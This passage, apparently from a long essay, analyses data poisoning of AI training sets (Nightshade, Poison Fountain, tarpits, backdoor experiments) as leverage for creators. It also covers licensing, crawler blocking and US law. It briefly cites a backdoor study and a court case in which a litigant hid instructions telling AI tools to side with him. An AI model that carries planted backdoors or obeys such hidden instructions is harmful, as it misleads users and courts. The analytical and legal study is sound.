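Altering data can affect a model in ways that withholding it cannot. In the backdoor experiments, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. By the 2022 formula, withholding that share of ordinary text would raise the data-dependent part of the error by less than one part in two million. Withholding a page removes only what the model would have learned from it, and the model can usually learn the same thing from thousands of other pages.

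Withheld or altered data can greatly affect a model without costing the developer much. A backdoor, for example, costs nothing until someone triggers or finds it. If someone finds it, the developer has to pay for an investigation and perhaps for retraining, but may never learn who planted it or why.

This makes poisoning hard to use in bargaining. Creators who withhold data can supply it again once the company meets their demand. Poisoners can promise to stop, which may have some value for the next model, but they cannot undo what the current model has learned. They would also struggle to prove that they caused a particular error. Anonymous poisoning may still make companies more careful about scraping, as the fear of a lawsuit does, but it would not give any particular creator a place in negotiations.

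A company that detects altered data can throw it away. Vincent and colleagues write that poisoning then "reduces" to a data strike, in which people withhold their data. Some people want that result. The browser tool AdNauseam, for example, clicks every advertisement on a page to make the record of clicks useless. If the company can clean the data instead, as LightShed does with Nightshade pictures, the creator has no leverage.

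Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026) point out in *Test-Time Collective Action* that altered data works only if the company trains on it, which users can rarely control. A company can also use data it collected earlier, which makes both altering and withholding new data less effective. For example, a blogger who blocks crawlers today cannot remove her earlier posts from the archives developers already have.

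### Where the leverage has moved

Nicholas Vincent, who led the work on simulated strikes, reconsiders the theory in his 2026 *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*. He accepts that damaging a model's general abilities by collective action is harder than ever, because training sets have grown so much. One person's data might raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% in a dataset of ten people, but it makes almost no difference in a dataset of ten million.

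AI companies now sell general-purpose models in many specialised fields, and in some of them only a handful of people know the subject well. Those people have rare data, and they can judge whether a model's answers are right. Developers need these judgements, called evaluation data, to find out whether a model is good enough for the field. Vincent thinks experts who withhold evaluation data could gain a great deal of leverage, especially in the short term. He expects companies to rely less on public data and more on licensed, private and synthetic data, which he thinks shifts leverage to whoever can supply what is still scarce.

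This is plausible, and it fits the finding that strikes by people with unusual tastes did the most damage where nobody else could supply similar data. But the evidence is weaker than for the film ratings. Vincent cites research on benchmarks that no longer distinguish between good models, but no simulation of a strike by evaluators. Experts may also have less power in fields such as programming, where software can check much of a model's work.

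The people who can supply scarce data are mostly not the ones who use poisoning tools. A specialist in a rare disease may be hard to replace as an evaluator, while a blogger's posts are a tiny part of a huge supply of general text. An illustrator is somewhere in between, because she is the only source of new work in her own style, but a company can sell an image generator that wasn't trained on it. If bargaining power comes from scarce data, letting creators poison ordinary web pages does little to help them negotiate, and the experts don't need poisoning because they can refuse to work.

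Vincent limits his advice to methods that are "lawful and legible", which include withholding data and switching between AI products. He calls poisoning "ethically and legally complicated" but doesn't rule it out. He says that some people may have reason to prefer it, and that some forms are clearly legal even if they break a website's terms of service.

His main practical argument is that an individual loses very little by taking the lawful steps. Users currently gain almost nothing by letting companies train on their chats, so they may as well opt out and keep their bargaining power for later. Switching has also become easier, since most chat histories are plain text they can take with them.

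The 2020 paper also gives a moral reason for caution about poisoning, which is deceptive by nature and could damage systems that support medical decisions, block hate speech or make technology accessible to disabled people. A data strike can also make those systems worse, but without giving them false data.

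## What has made AI companies pay or ask permission

A company is more likely to give in to a threat if it knows what the creators want and if refusing would hurt it more than agreeing. It also needs someone to negotiate with and some assurance that the harm will stop once it agrees. People who make threats easily forget to give that assurance. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that threatening to shoot someone if he takes another step only works if he expects to be safe when he stops.

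Here is how creators' main options do on these tests:

| Option | Clear demand | Cost to the company | Creators can end the harm | Someone to negotiate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | If the organisers state one | Small, unless the data is scarce | Yes, by supplying data again | Only if the strikers accept a representative |
| Blocking | Usually: pay or stay out | Loses new pages, keeps old ones | Yes, by changing a setting | The site owner, or a service such as Cloudflare |
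| Lawsuit | Yes, in the complaint | Can be enormous | Yes, by settling | The plaintiffs' lawyers |
| Poison | Rarely | Uncertain and hard to trace | Only for files not yet copied | Usually nobody |

Lawsuits, especially class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, work best for making AI companies pay or ask permission. A settlement ends the claims of everyone in the group who has not opted out, so a company that pays does not have to face those claims again.

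Poisoning does badly on most of the tests. A company can't learn from an altered picture what the artist would accept, and the thousands of people who use Nightshade have no common representative. A licence fee would not satisfy Poison Fountain's operators.

### Poison after a deal

Even if a company agrees to pay an illustrator who has posted 200 pictures altered with Nightshade, copies will remain on social media, in web archives and in datasets that other people have downloaded. The company's crawler may later collect those copies, so the company runs much the same risk of training on poisoned pictures as one that scrapes without paying.

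Her defenders can reply that she can still sell the clean originals. She could also give the company a list of her altered files, so that its engineers can delete them before the next training run. A website owner can do something similar by serving clean pages to the crawlers of companies that have paid. These options answer the objection completely for a company that trains only on licensed work.

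A company that mixes licensed and scraped data can still scrape poisoned work from creators it hasn't paid. If 100 illustrators have each published one poisoned dog picture and the company pays one of them, 99 poisoned pictures remain. Her promise to stop poisoning therefore gives the company very little protection by itself. To offer more, she would need to belong to a group whose representative could make the promise for all its members.

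### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

In 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for using pirated books to train its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, in the largest known copyright settlement in the United States. According to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the deal covers more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. A judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025. Another gave final approval in July 2026 and rejected arguments that the sum was too small, as The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports.

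US copyright law lets a court award a fixed sum for each work, normally at least $750 and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, that is about $360 million to $72 billion, so even a company confident of its case would pay a lot to avoid the risk.

The settlement is weaker evidence that companies must pay for training. The first judge had ruled that training on copyrighted books was not illegal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic therefore paid because of how it got the books, and the settlement gave it no licence for future training. A company that bought and scanned the same books would not face this claim.

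Poisoning can't have caused the payment either, because Anthropic had downloaded copies of published books, and nothing the authors did to their websites would have changed those files.

### Licensing deals

Some companies have signed licences without first losing in court. OpenAI licensed part of the Associated Press's archive in July 2023, months before the Chicago team made Nightshade public, so fear of that tool played no part in that deal. In May 2024 OpenAI signed a deal with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Both sellers had big archives, a steady supply of fresh news and enough money to sue. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, but few bloggers have any of them.

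In August 2023, while negotiating with OpenAI, the New York Times used its robots.txt file to block the company's crawler and signaled that it might sue. *A Harbinger of the Future of Content* (2023), a blog post on data leverage, describes this as the start of a data strike and notes that CNN and others also blocked the crawler. The post compares publishers to workers, who usually need a whole union to win a big pay rise.

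The block didn't produce a deal with OpenAI before the Times sued the company that December. In May 2025 the newspaper licensed its articles to Amazon instead, for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Amazon knew by then that the Times was willing to sue, but it may just have wanted the articles for its products. The Times was suing OpenAI and withholding articles from it at the same time, so outsiders can't separate the effects of the two.

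The same post points out that a newspaper that withholds its articles from training data could lose ground to a rival that embraces AI, and that models may serve people badly if nobody like them contributes. An AI company that knows a publisher wants to appear in its answers can also offer that publisher less money.

### Charging crawlers for entry

Cloudflare has tried to use blocking to make AI companies pay for content. In July 2025, it launched a private test of pay-per-crawl, which lets website owners set a price for each request from an AI crawler and blocks crawlers whose operators don't pay. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later planned to block AI training bots by default on pages that carry advertisements, starting on 15 September 2026. The default matters because many website owners never change their settings.

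Cloudflare's newer Monetization Gateway uses a payment protocol called x402. When a program requests a page, the server replies with a price, and the program pays and requests the page again. Payments are in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) invited website owners to join a waiting list in July. The service had reached a closed test by October, according to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026).

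A price for each request doesn't reflect how much a page is worth to an AI company, whose chatbot may read it once and use it in thousands of answers. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes a scheme in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher. The scheme is weak because it relies on the companies' own reports. A publisher can see which crawlers visit her site, but not what a company does with the page afterwards.

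Some evidence suggests that AI companies will pay for help with crawling. Cloudflare's chief executive says OpenAI pays for hints about when pages have changed, according to Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*. These hints save OpenAI from fetching the same pages repeatedly. OpenAI is paying for efficiency, not for permission to train, so this is weak evidence of what blocking can achieve. It does suggest that website owners can sometimes get further by offering something a scraper can't take.

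Blocking is a better bargaining tool than poison because a site owner can lift a block immediately and Cloudflare can negotiate for many sites together. The payment services are still in testing, so it is not yet clear whether an ordinary blogger will earn more than a few cents.

### Opt-out signals and what they cost others

An opt-out signal such as robots.txt is easier to set up than a block, but it works only if the crawler's operator honors it. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit profits when publishers worry about this, and its figures cover only its own customers' sites. If the figures are roughly right, most requests complied, but the minority that didn't could still be enough to copy every page on a site.

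The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is working on better signals between publishers and crawlers. One working group wants to let publishers state separately whether crawlers may use a page for training, for generating answers or for search. Another is developing a way for bots to prove their identity cryptographically, so a site can tell a company's real crawler from an impostor.

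Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized both efforts on Techdirt in June 2026. She accepts that AI bots overload some websites. But journalists also scrape pages to investigate discrimination, the Internet Archive copies pages to preserve them, and some tools for disabled people depend on automated access. If sites admit only approved bots, their owners could shut out competitors or critics, and researchers and start-ups might be unable to pay for access.

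This is a good argument against a single list of approved bots, but a weaker one against refusing AI training in particular, because a site can block training crawlers and still admit an archive. However, small archives and university projects have to prove who they are to thousands of sites, while a large company only has to build a system for doing this once.

Blocking still harms archives less than poisoning does. A site that blocks the Internet Archive leaves a gap in the record, but if it serves false pages to every unfamiliar crawler, historians may mistake those pages for what readers saw at the time.

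### Three scrapes of Cara

Cara is a picture-sharing site that the photographer Jingna Zhang launched in 2023 for artists who don't want their work used to train AI. It automatically attaches "NoAI" tags, which ask scrapers not to use a picture for training, and works with Glaze, according to Creative Bloq's *The rise of Cara*. It also has a robots.txt file that excludes AI crawlers, and software to stop bots. Its membership jumped from 40,000 to over a million after Meta announced that it would train on Facebook and Instagram pictures.

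None of this stopped three people from scraping the site in August 2026. PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026) reports that the first took more than 12 million images and wrote on Reddit that it had been a "fun project" costing under $10. His scraping cost Jingna Zhang "a few thousand dollars" in server fees, according to Nanda (2026) in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats*. Two days later, a first-time scraper using AI tools collected about 9 million image links. A third person took about 123,000 images along with members' names, locations and comments, according to 林 (2026) in *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找*.

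The first scraper deleted his dataset and apologised after he saw how hurt the artists were. He then built a tool that let members check whether the second scraper had taken their pictures. He and Jingna Zhang are now developing a larger tool, Lantern, which would compare fingerprints of artists' pictures with newly published datasets and alert the artists to any match.

That was a real concession, but it came from remorse, which artists can't count on. In late August, the second scraper's dataset was still on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, despite many requests to remove it. Hugging Face said the dataset held only links to public pictures, not copies. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026), some AI enthusiasts on Reddit called the first scraper a hero, while others said he had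 shown no respect for the artists' boundaries.

The scrapers were individuals, so the case doesn't show that AI companies ignore NoAI tags. PetaPixel also points out that training an image model from scratch takes billions of captioned pictures, far more than Cara has. But 12 million pictures are plenty to adapt an existing model.

A tag on a website is also easy to lose, because someone who downloads a finished dataset may never see the page the tag was on. Glaze and Nightshade have an advantage over notices because they change the picture itself, and that change stays in every copy.

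Nightshade still wouldn't have harmed the people who copied Cara, only those who later trained a model on the dataset, possibly without knowing where the pictures came from. It wouldn't have reduced the server bill or protected anyone's name and location. By late August, Jingna Zhang had raised $70,000 for legal action, which at least targets the scrapers.

In September another art platform, ArtStation, said under new owners that it would make protection against AI training the default, as Plunkett (2026) reports in *ArtStation Has New Owners*. Artists may well have pushed it to do so, or the owners may have seen a way to attract members. Either way, the concession came from a platform that depends on artists, and AI companies mostly don't depend on them.

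### Could poison make licensing cheaper than cleaning?

Ben Zhao, who co-developed Nightshade, told Scientific American that poison could "theoretically" push AI companies to pay for pictures instead of cleaning scraped ones. He gave no figures there, but a rough calculation helps. A company that wants $N$ pictures saves money by licensing them if

$$N\ell < Nc + R$$

where $\ell$ is the licence fee for one picture, $c$ is the cost of collecting and checking one, and $R$ is the expected loss from everything that can still go wrong, such as poison the check misses or a lawsuit.

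Licensing five billion pictures at just one cent each would cost $50 million. If a detector checked 100 pictures a second on a rented chip that costs $3 an hour, checking them all would take about 14,000 hours of chip time and cost about $42,000. Collecting the pictures may cost little more, if the first Cara scraper's cost of $10 for 12 million pictures is typical. The speed and prices are assumptions, but cleaning would still be cheaper than licensing even if they were wrong by a factor of several hundred.

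So poison can push companies towards licences only by raising $R$. A new poison that no detector recognises could force a company to retrain a model, which might cost many millions. The risk falls again once researchers publish a working detector, as they did for Nightshade. A lawsuit can raise $R$ much further. The Anthropic settlement was 30 times the $50 million in this example.

Another difficulty with Zhao's argument is that licensing one illustrator's work saves a company almost nothing, because it still has to check the other pictures it scrapes. The company would save much only if it stopped scraping altogether, or if so many artists licensed their work together that it could do without the rest.

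The argument is stronger for text and code. Finding a false fact in text or a swapped branch in code takes a capable AI model, and the models Zhang and colleagues tested made many mistakes. But to avoid that expense, a company would need enough licensed text to replace the open web.

Fear of poisoning may have influenced a deal without the public knowing, since a company worried about its data would have little reason to say so. But other factors adequately explain all the payments described above, and several involved files that no creator could have poisoned.

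### Bargaining as a group

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and artists appoint organisations to negotiate for them. It starts from the familiar economic problem that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero, even when it was expensive to produce. Copyright and secrecy used to limit this, but AI makes it easier to extract what is useful from a public text without copying its wording.

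Under the paper's proposal, members would pool their data with a trusted organisation, which would decide who may use it and on what terms. Besides payment, the organisation could demand reports on how a company uses the data or forbid certain uses. Members would also have to prevent companies from training on the data without negotiating, because companies won't pay for data they can crawl for free. None of the paper's six recommendations involves supplying false data.

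Unlike individual poisoners, an organisation like this has a stated demand, a representative and the ability to resume supplying files. It could also guarantee that its files are clean. That guarantee would be worth more if the open web were full of poison, which is probably the best argument that poison helps creators bargain. But spam and AI-generated junk already give buyers a reason to want clean data.

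The main obstacle to collective bargaining by creators in the United States is antitrust law. If competing illustrators agree on a minimum price, a court may treat them as a cartel, even if each of them is small. Employees can form unions without this risk, but freelancers mostly can't. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice for a safe harbour, a rule stating that such groups don't break the law. They add that individual states may be able to authorise some bargaining.

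Music shows that collective licensing can coexist with antitrust law. ASCAP and BMI, which license songs for hundreds of thousands of American songwriters, have operated under court-supervised agreements with the Justice Department since 1941. In September 2025 the Swedish songwriters' society STIM introduced a collective licence for AI training. Songwriters have an advantage with radio because stations play songs in public, whereas outsiders can rarely tell what a model was trained on.

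The 2025 paper makes a proposal but doesn't test it. It concedes that a group with too much power could become a harmful cartel. Pooling data doesn't make it scarce, so bloggers would have to sign up a huge number of people. Any group would also need better ways to measure what each member's data contributes, to set a price and divide the money, and the paper asks researchers to develop them.

### What a ban on poisoning would leave

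If a legislature banned protective poisoning, creators could still sue, block crawlers, strike or negotiate a licence. They could also leave a platform that sells their work, and use Lantern or a similar tool to find out who has copied it. They could keep using Glaze if the ban didn't cover cloaking. Large publishers would lose almost nothing, because their bargaining power comes from their archives and lawyers.

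An illustrator with no registered copyrights would be in a weaker position. The Anthropic settlement covered only books whose copyright had been registered, and blocking crawlers won't help her much once a stranger has put her portfolio in a public dataset. A ban on poisoning would remove one of the few risks AI companies face if they ignore her wishes.

This would cost her little money, and a legislature could replace the lost deterrent by letting her collect a fixed sum from any company that ignores an opt-out signal. The company that ignored her would then bear the penalty, and she could prove her claim without showing that a model had learned to draw dogs wrongly.

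## United States law on technical self-help

No American court or prosecutor appears to have dealt with protective poisoning. The closest ruling concerns a man who was suing a medical group and hid a message in one of his filings, telling AI tools to side with him. According to Paganini (2026), in *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions*, a Connecticut judge banned him from filing electronically. Judges have special powers over people who appear before them, so an illustrator can infer very little from this case about her own position, which depends on how courts would apply laws written for other problems.

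### Hacking law

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Most of its offences involve getting into someone else's computer without permission. A creator who poisons her work doesn't do that, because she posts the work and a crawler downloads it. But one offence, under 18 U.S.C. § 1030, requires no break-in. A person commits it if she knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage "without authorization" to a protected computer.

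The last element is the easiest to prove. A protected computer is any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which includes an AI company's servers.

Transmission is also fairly easy to show. A website owner who sets up a tarpit or joins Poison Fountain has arranged for her server to send tarpit or poisoned pages to crawlers. Courts have also read "transmission" broadly. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which it covered a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system. An illustrator who posts a Nightshade picture on Instagram has a better defence, because she sent the picture only to Instagram, and someone else's crawler caused the later transfer.

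The tools differ more clearly in intent, which matters because carelessness isn't enough for this offence. Someone who uses Glaze can say she only wanted to stop people from copying her style. A Nightshade user wants the model to draw dogs wrongly, at least if the company trains on her work without asking. Poison Fountain's operators have announced that they want to damage AI systems, which would make their intent easier to prove. Failing to cause damage wouldn't protect them, because the law also punishes attempts and conspiracies.

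The words "without authorization" apply here to the damage, and no company agrees to have its model damaged. A defendant would argue that the company's crawler requested the page and its engineers chose to train on it. Calo and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical in which teenagers train a lender's model to treat skateboarders as careful with money. The lender had invited the public to submit and rate examples, so the teenagers may only have done what it allowed. In a real case, a gambler found a sequence of buttons that made a poker machine declare him the winner, and the court declined to treat this as hacking because he hadn't bypassed any security.

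In 2011, however, a federal appeals court allowed a transmission claim against a union that had flooded a building company with calls and emails. Anyone could contact the company that way, but the flood made its systems harder to use. An open channel is therefore not a complete defence. But the union started the communication, whereas a crawler fetches the page itself.

The hardest element is "damage", which the CFAA defines as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, programs or systems. On a broad reading, a model that draws cats when people ask for dogs has lost some integrity. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues consider an experiment in which poisoned health data changed the drug doses of a tenth of patients by 359%. They think such an attack could plausibly violate the CFAA, because prosecutors could call the poisoned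 examples "code" that damaged the model. But they also ask when an innocuous input becomes malicious, and at what point a model counts as damaged.

On a narrow reading of the CFAA, damage means spoiling something that was intact, as a virus does when it corrupts files. A poisoned page leaves the company's other files as they were, and the company's software then calculates the model's weights as designed, from data its engineers selected. A library that acquires a book full of errors has a worse collection, but the book's author hasn't damaged the library. The narrow reading has some support in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where the Supreme Court described the damage and loss covered by the CFAA as technological harm, such as corrupted files. Courts also tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

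The narrow reading seems better when a crawler fetches a page uninvited from the creator's own site. Under a broader reading, a blogger who publishes a false rumour hoping that a chatbot will learn it might be committing a federal crime. The argument for the narrow reading is weaker for a backdoor, because a hidden trigger that takes control of a model's output works much more like malicious code.

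Here is how the elements apply to three practices:

| Element | Nightshade picture on the artist's site | Tarpit | Poison Fountain page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to damage | Arguable | Usually only to waste the crawler's time | Clear for the operators, less so for website owners |
| Possible damage | Integrity of the model | Availability of the crawler | Integrity of the model |
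| Best defence | The company chose to train on the picture | The operator can set a limit and leave | The company chose to copy and train on the page |

A first offence can bring up to ten years in prison if it causes at least $5,000 in losses within a year, affects ten or more computers, or potentially interferes with someone's medical care. Smaller offences of this type can bring up to a year in prison, although Calo and colleagues describe the $5,000 minimum as applying to most prosecutions. A company can also sue if it meets the same $5,000 threshold. Its losses can include the cost of investigating the damage and restoring the system, so the cost of retraining a model might count. The company would still have to identify whose page caused the problem.

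The CFAA also poses a risk to creators who want to use poison in bargaining. The Act makes it a separate crime to threaten damage to a protected computer in order to extort money. An illustrator who writes to a company, "Pay me or I will keep poisoning your model", is in much more legal danger than one who posts the same pictures and says nothing. She could argue that the pictures do no "damage" in the legal sense, or that asking for a licence fee she believes she is owed isn't extortion, but she would be unwise to rely on either argument. A legislature that wanted creators to be able to use poison as leverage would first have to address this offence.

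*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) suggests that wire fraud charges could often succeed against AI attacks where the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't, if the attack causes financial loss. The charge fits someone who tricks a bank's software better than a creator who poisons her own site, because wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, and the creator usually gets nothing from the AI company. She would be at risk if she sold poisoned files as clean ones.

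A crawler usually doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, a federal appeals court found that scraping public profiles probably didn't violate the act, because a page open to everyone requires no authorisation. A blogger therefore can't normally claim to be fighting off a hacker, though she might if the crawler had got past a password.

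### Contracts and lawsuits by AI companies

A blogger has no contract promising accurate pages to the companies that crawl her blog, so they can't sue her for breach of contract if the pages are inaccurate. But she may have agreed to a platform's terms. Many platforms forbid harmful code or deceptive content and could close her account for posting it. This risk is greater for people who use Slopinator to upload broken projects to GitHub than for someone with her own site.

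A site's terms of use can give its owner a contract claim. According to Ropes & Gray, courts generally enforce terms that visitors accept by ticking a box, but are reluctant to enforce terms that are only available through a link, unless visitors had real notice of them. LinkedIn eventually won its case against hiQ on contract grounds. Reddit is making a similar claim against Anthropic, which it sued in June 2025 for allegedly taking posts without a licence.

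Notice also matters if a company accuses a poisoner of fraud, because the company would have to show that it reasonably relied on a false statement she made to influence it. A company that ignored a notice saying "no AI training, and automated visitors may receive false pages" would struggle to show that. Some scholars cited by Ropes & Gray argue that robots.txt can serve as legal notice even if no human reads it. That would help a blogger whose file excludes crawlers from her tarpit, but not Poison Fountain, which responds to requests for robots.txt with generated text.

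Another possible claim is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, including a computer. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails hadn't damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. Intel's objection was to what the emails said. An AI company suing over a false page would face a similar difficulty, at least in California, because the page harms the model through its content. Website owners may well have a stronger claim under the same tort against crawlers that overload their servers.

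### When a stranger gets hurt

Someone harmed by a model's false answer could try to sue the person who planted the falsehood. The obvious precedent, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), at first seems to favour the poisoner. Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after they consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and then picked and ate wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher wasn't liable, because the strict rules for defective products didn't cover the ideas in a book and a publisher had no duty to check an author's facts. The judges worried that a different rule would make people afraid to publish.

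But Putnam hadn't known about the errors. A poisoner plants them on purpose, and American tort law treats deliberate lies more harshly. Under a widely cited rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law, someone who knowingly makes a false statement can be liable for physical harm if she should realise that people are likely to act on it dangerously. *Winter* would therefore offer little protection to a poisoner who publishes a false drug dose.

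The *Winter* court also made an exception for some technical material. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as tools, and the judges suggested that software might be another example if it doesn't work as designed. Deliberately faulty code might therefore carry more legal risk than deliberately faulty prose. However, the rules on defective products mostly apply to commercial sellers, so they are a poor fit for a free code snippet on a blog.

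A victim would mainly struggle to prove that this particular page caused the model's answer, and that the harm was foreseeable even though a company had copied the page, trained on it and sold the resulting model. She would probably sue the company first, since it has more money and is easier to find than the page's creator. That case isn't simple either. Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that courts had no industry standard for judging whether a developer had been negligent in defending a model.

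*Katko v. Briney* (1971) is the best-known American case on harmful traps. An Iowa couple, tired of break-ins at an unoccupied farmhouse, wired a shotgun to a bedroom door. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door and was badly wounded in the leg. The jury awarded him $30,000, and Iowa's Supreme Court upheld the verdict, holding that property owners may not protect an empty building with force likely to kill or seriously injure, even against a thief.

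Some traps would still be lawful under this comparison. An owner can put up barbed wire, and a tarpit or a picture that corrupts what a model learns about dogs is much closer to barbed wire than to a shotgun. A deliberate security hole in medical software is closer to the shotgun, and worse in one respect, because the person hurt may be a patient who never took anything. The case suggests courts would care more about the kind of injury a trap can cause than about how badly the intruder behaved.

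Poisoning can also break laws that aren't specific to AI. In *Turning Fake Data into Fake News*, Tomlinson, Patterson and Torrance list fraud, nuisance, libel, slander and privacy among the legal tools against people who corrupt training sets. For example, a page that falsely accuses a real person of a crime can be libellous even if no crawler visits it.

### Free speech

The First Amendment would make a ban on data poisoning difficult to write. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor. The six justices in the majority didn't agree on the test to apply, but they rejected the idea that a statement loses all protection just because it is false. Laws against fraud, perjury and defamation are different because they require more than a lie, usually some specific harm or deception.

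A law against "publishing false information that may enter AI training data" would therefore probably fail. It would cover r/poisonai's jokes about rabies, much fiction and false claims on politicians' websites. Congress repaired the medal law in 2013 by limiting it to people who lie about honours to obtain money or another tangible benefit. The same limit would exclude most protective poisoners, because they gain nothing tangible. To reach them, a legislature would do better to require both intent to damage a system and actual or likely serious harm.

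Nightshade raises a slightly different question, because its changes to a picture aren't meant to tell human viewers anything. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech but applied a less demanding test, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A narrow rule against alterations that damage software could survive on similar grounds. The government would still have to show real harm, which is hard as long as nobody can name a commercial model that Nightshade has damaged.

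### May a developer strip the cloak?

Developers who remove protection from a picture might be breaking the law themselves. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects technical locks on copyrighted works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* distinguishes access controls, which keep people from getting at a work, from copy controls, which protect the owner's rights in other ways, such as by preventing copying. The lock on a DVD does both. The statute, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, bans breaking an access control. For copy controls, it bans only making or supplying tools to break them.

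Glaze is probably not an access control. An access control must require some information, process or treatment, applied with the owner's authority, before anyone can get at the work. According to Stoel Rives' *The Anti-Circumvention Rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, a congressional report compared breaking such a control to breaking into a locked room to get a copy of a book. A Glazed picture isn't locked away, because people and crawlers can open it like any other file.

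The copy-control argument is only slightly stronger. A copy control must limit the use of one of the copyright owner's rights. Glaze doesn't prevent anyone from copying the file. It hinders imitation of the artist's style, which copyright doesn't protect. An artist could answer that training involves making copies and that Glaze makes those copies useless to a forger. If a court accepted this, people who build or share software for removing cloaks could be liable, but a forger who only used the software would not violate this part of the law. The ban also mainly covers tools designed or marketed for removing protections, so it would hardly affect the general image models that can now clean up a protected picture.

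Shan and colleagues argue that applying Glaze probably counts as both an explicit opt-out and a measure to control access, though they call the legal question open. An opt-out alone isn't enough under section 1201. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York ruled that OpenAI hadn't violated that section by allegedly crawling sites against their robots.txt instructions, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025). The judge compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Glaze does more than robots.txt because it interferes with what a model learns, but it doesn't block access to the work either.

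Music companies have a better argument in their lawsuits over "stream-ripping", or saving a song from a service meant only to play it. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) describes a claim by major record labels that the AI music company Suno ripped songs from YouTube for training. Defendants in such cases reply that YouTube lets everyone watch its videos and restricts only downloading, so its protection is a copy control, which they may lawfully bypass. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* cites a 2017 ruling that supports this argument. PayAuthors' *Music company Poseidon Wave Media sues Black Forest Labs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a music company accused the maker of the FLUX models of training on ripped copies of 236 songs and recordings.

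If the AI companies win the argument over YouTube, a cloak has almost no chance of counting as an access control, because YouTube's system at least makes downloading harder and a cloak does not. If the record labels win, an artist would still have to explain what her cloak keeps a crawler from reaching. She might also have to prove infringement, because appeals courts disagree on whether someone can sue over broken access controls alone (Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues, 2026, *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*).

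A written notice may give an artist more legal protection than a cloak. Section 1202 of the DMCA forbids removing "copyright management information" from a work, such as its title, the owner's name or the terms of use. Bersh argues in *Beyond Infringement* (2026) that this rule is dangerously broad for AI companies, because training inevitably separates works from this information. Plaintiffs don't have to prove infringement, damages can be enormous, and courts generally haven't accepted fair use as a defence. She wants courts to limit liability to outputs that exactly match the training data. A federal appeals court heard arguments on that question in February 2026, in a case about GitHub's coding assistant.

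It would be odd to treat a cloak as copyright management information, since altered pixels don't name an owner or state any terms, and Bersh's article doesn't suggest doing so. An artist who wants to rely on section 1202 should put her name and a "no AI training" notice in the file. She could still lose, because the law requires some intent or knowledge connected with infringement, and a judge held in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) that a section 1202 claim fails if the training is fair use.

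### Is training without permission a wrong?

Fair use allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. In 2025, federal trial judges applied this test to AI training in three important cases and reached different results.

In February, a judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database to train a search tool. The tool competed directly with that database and didn't generate text, so the ruling is less relevant to chatbots than one might assume from its timing.

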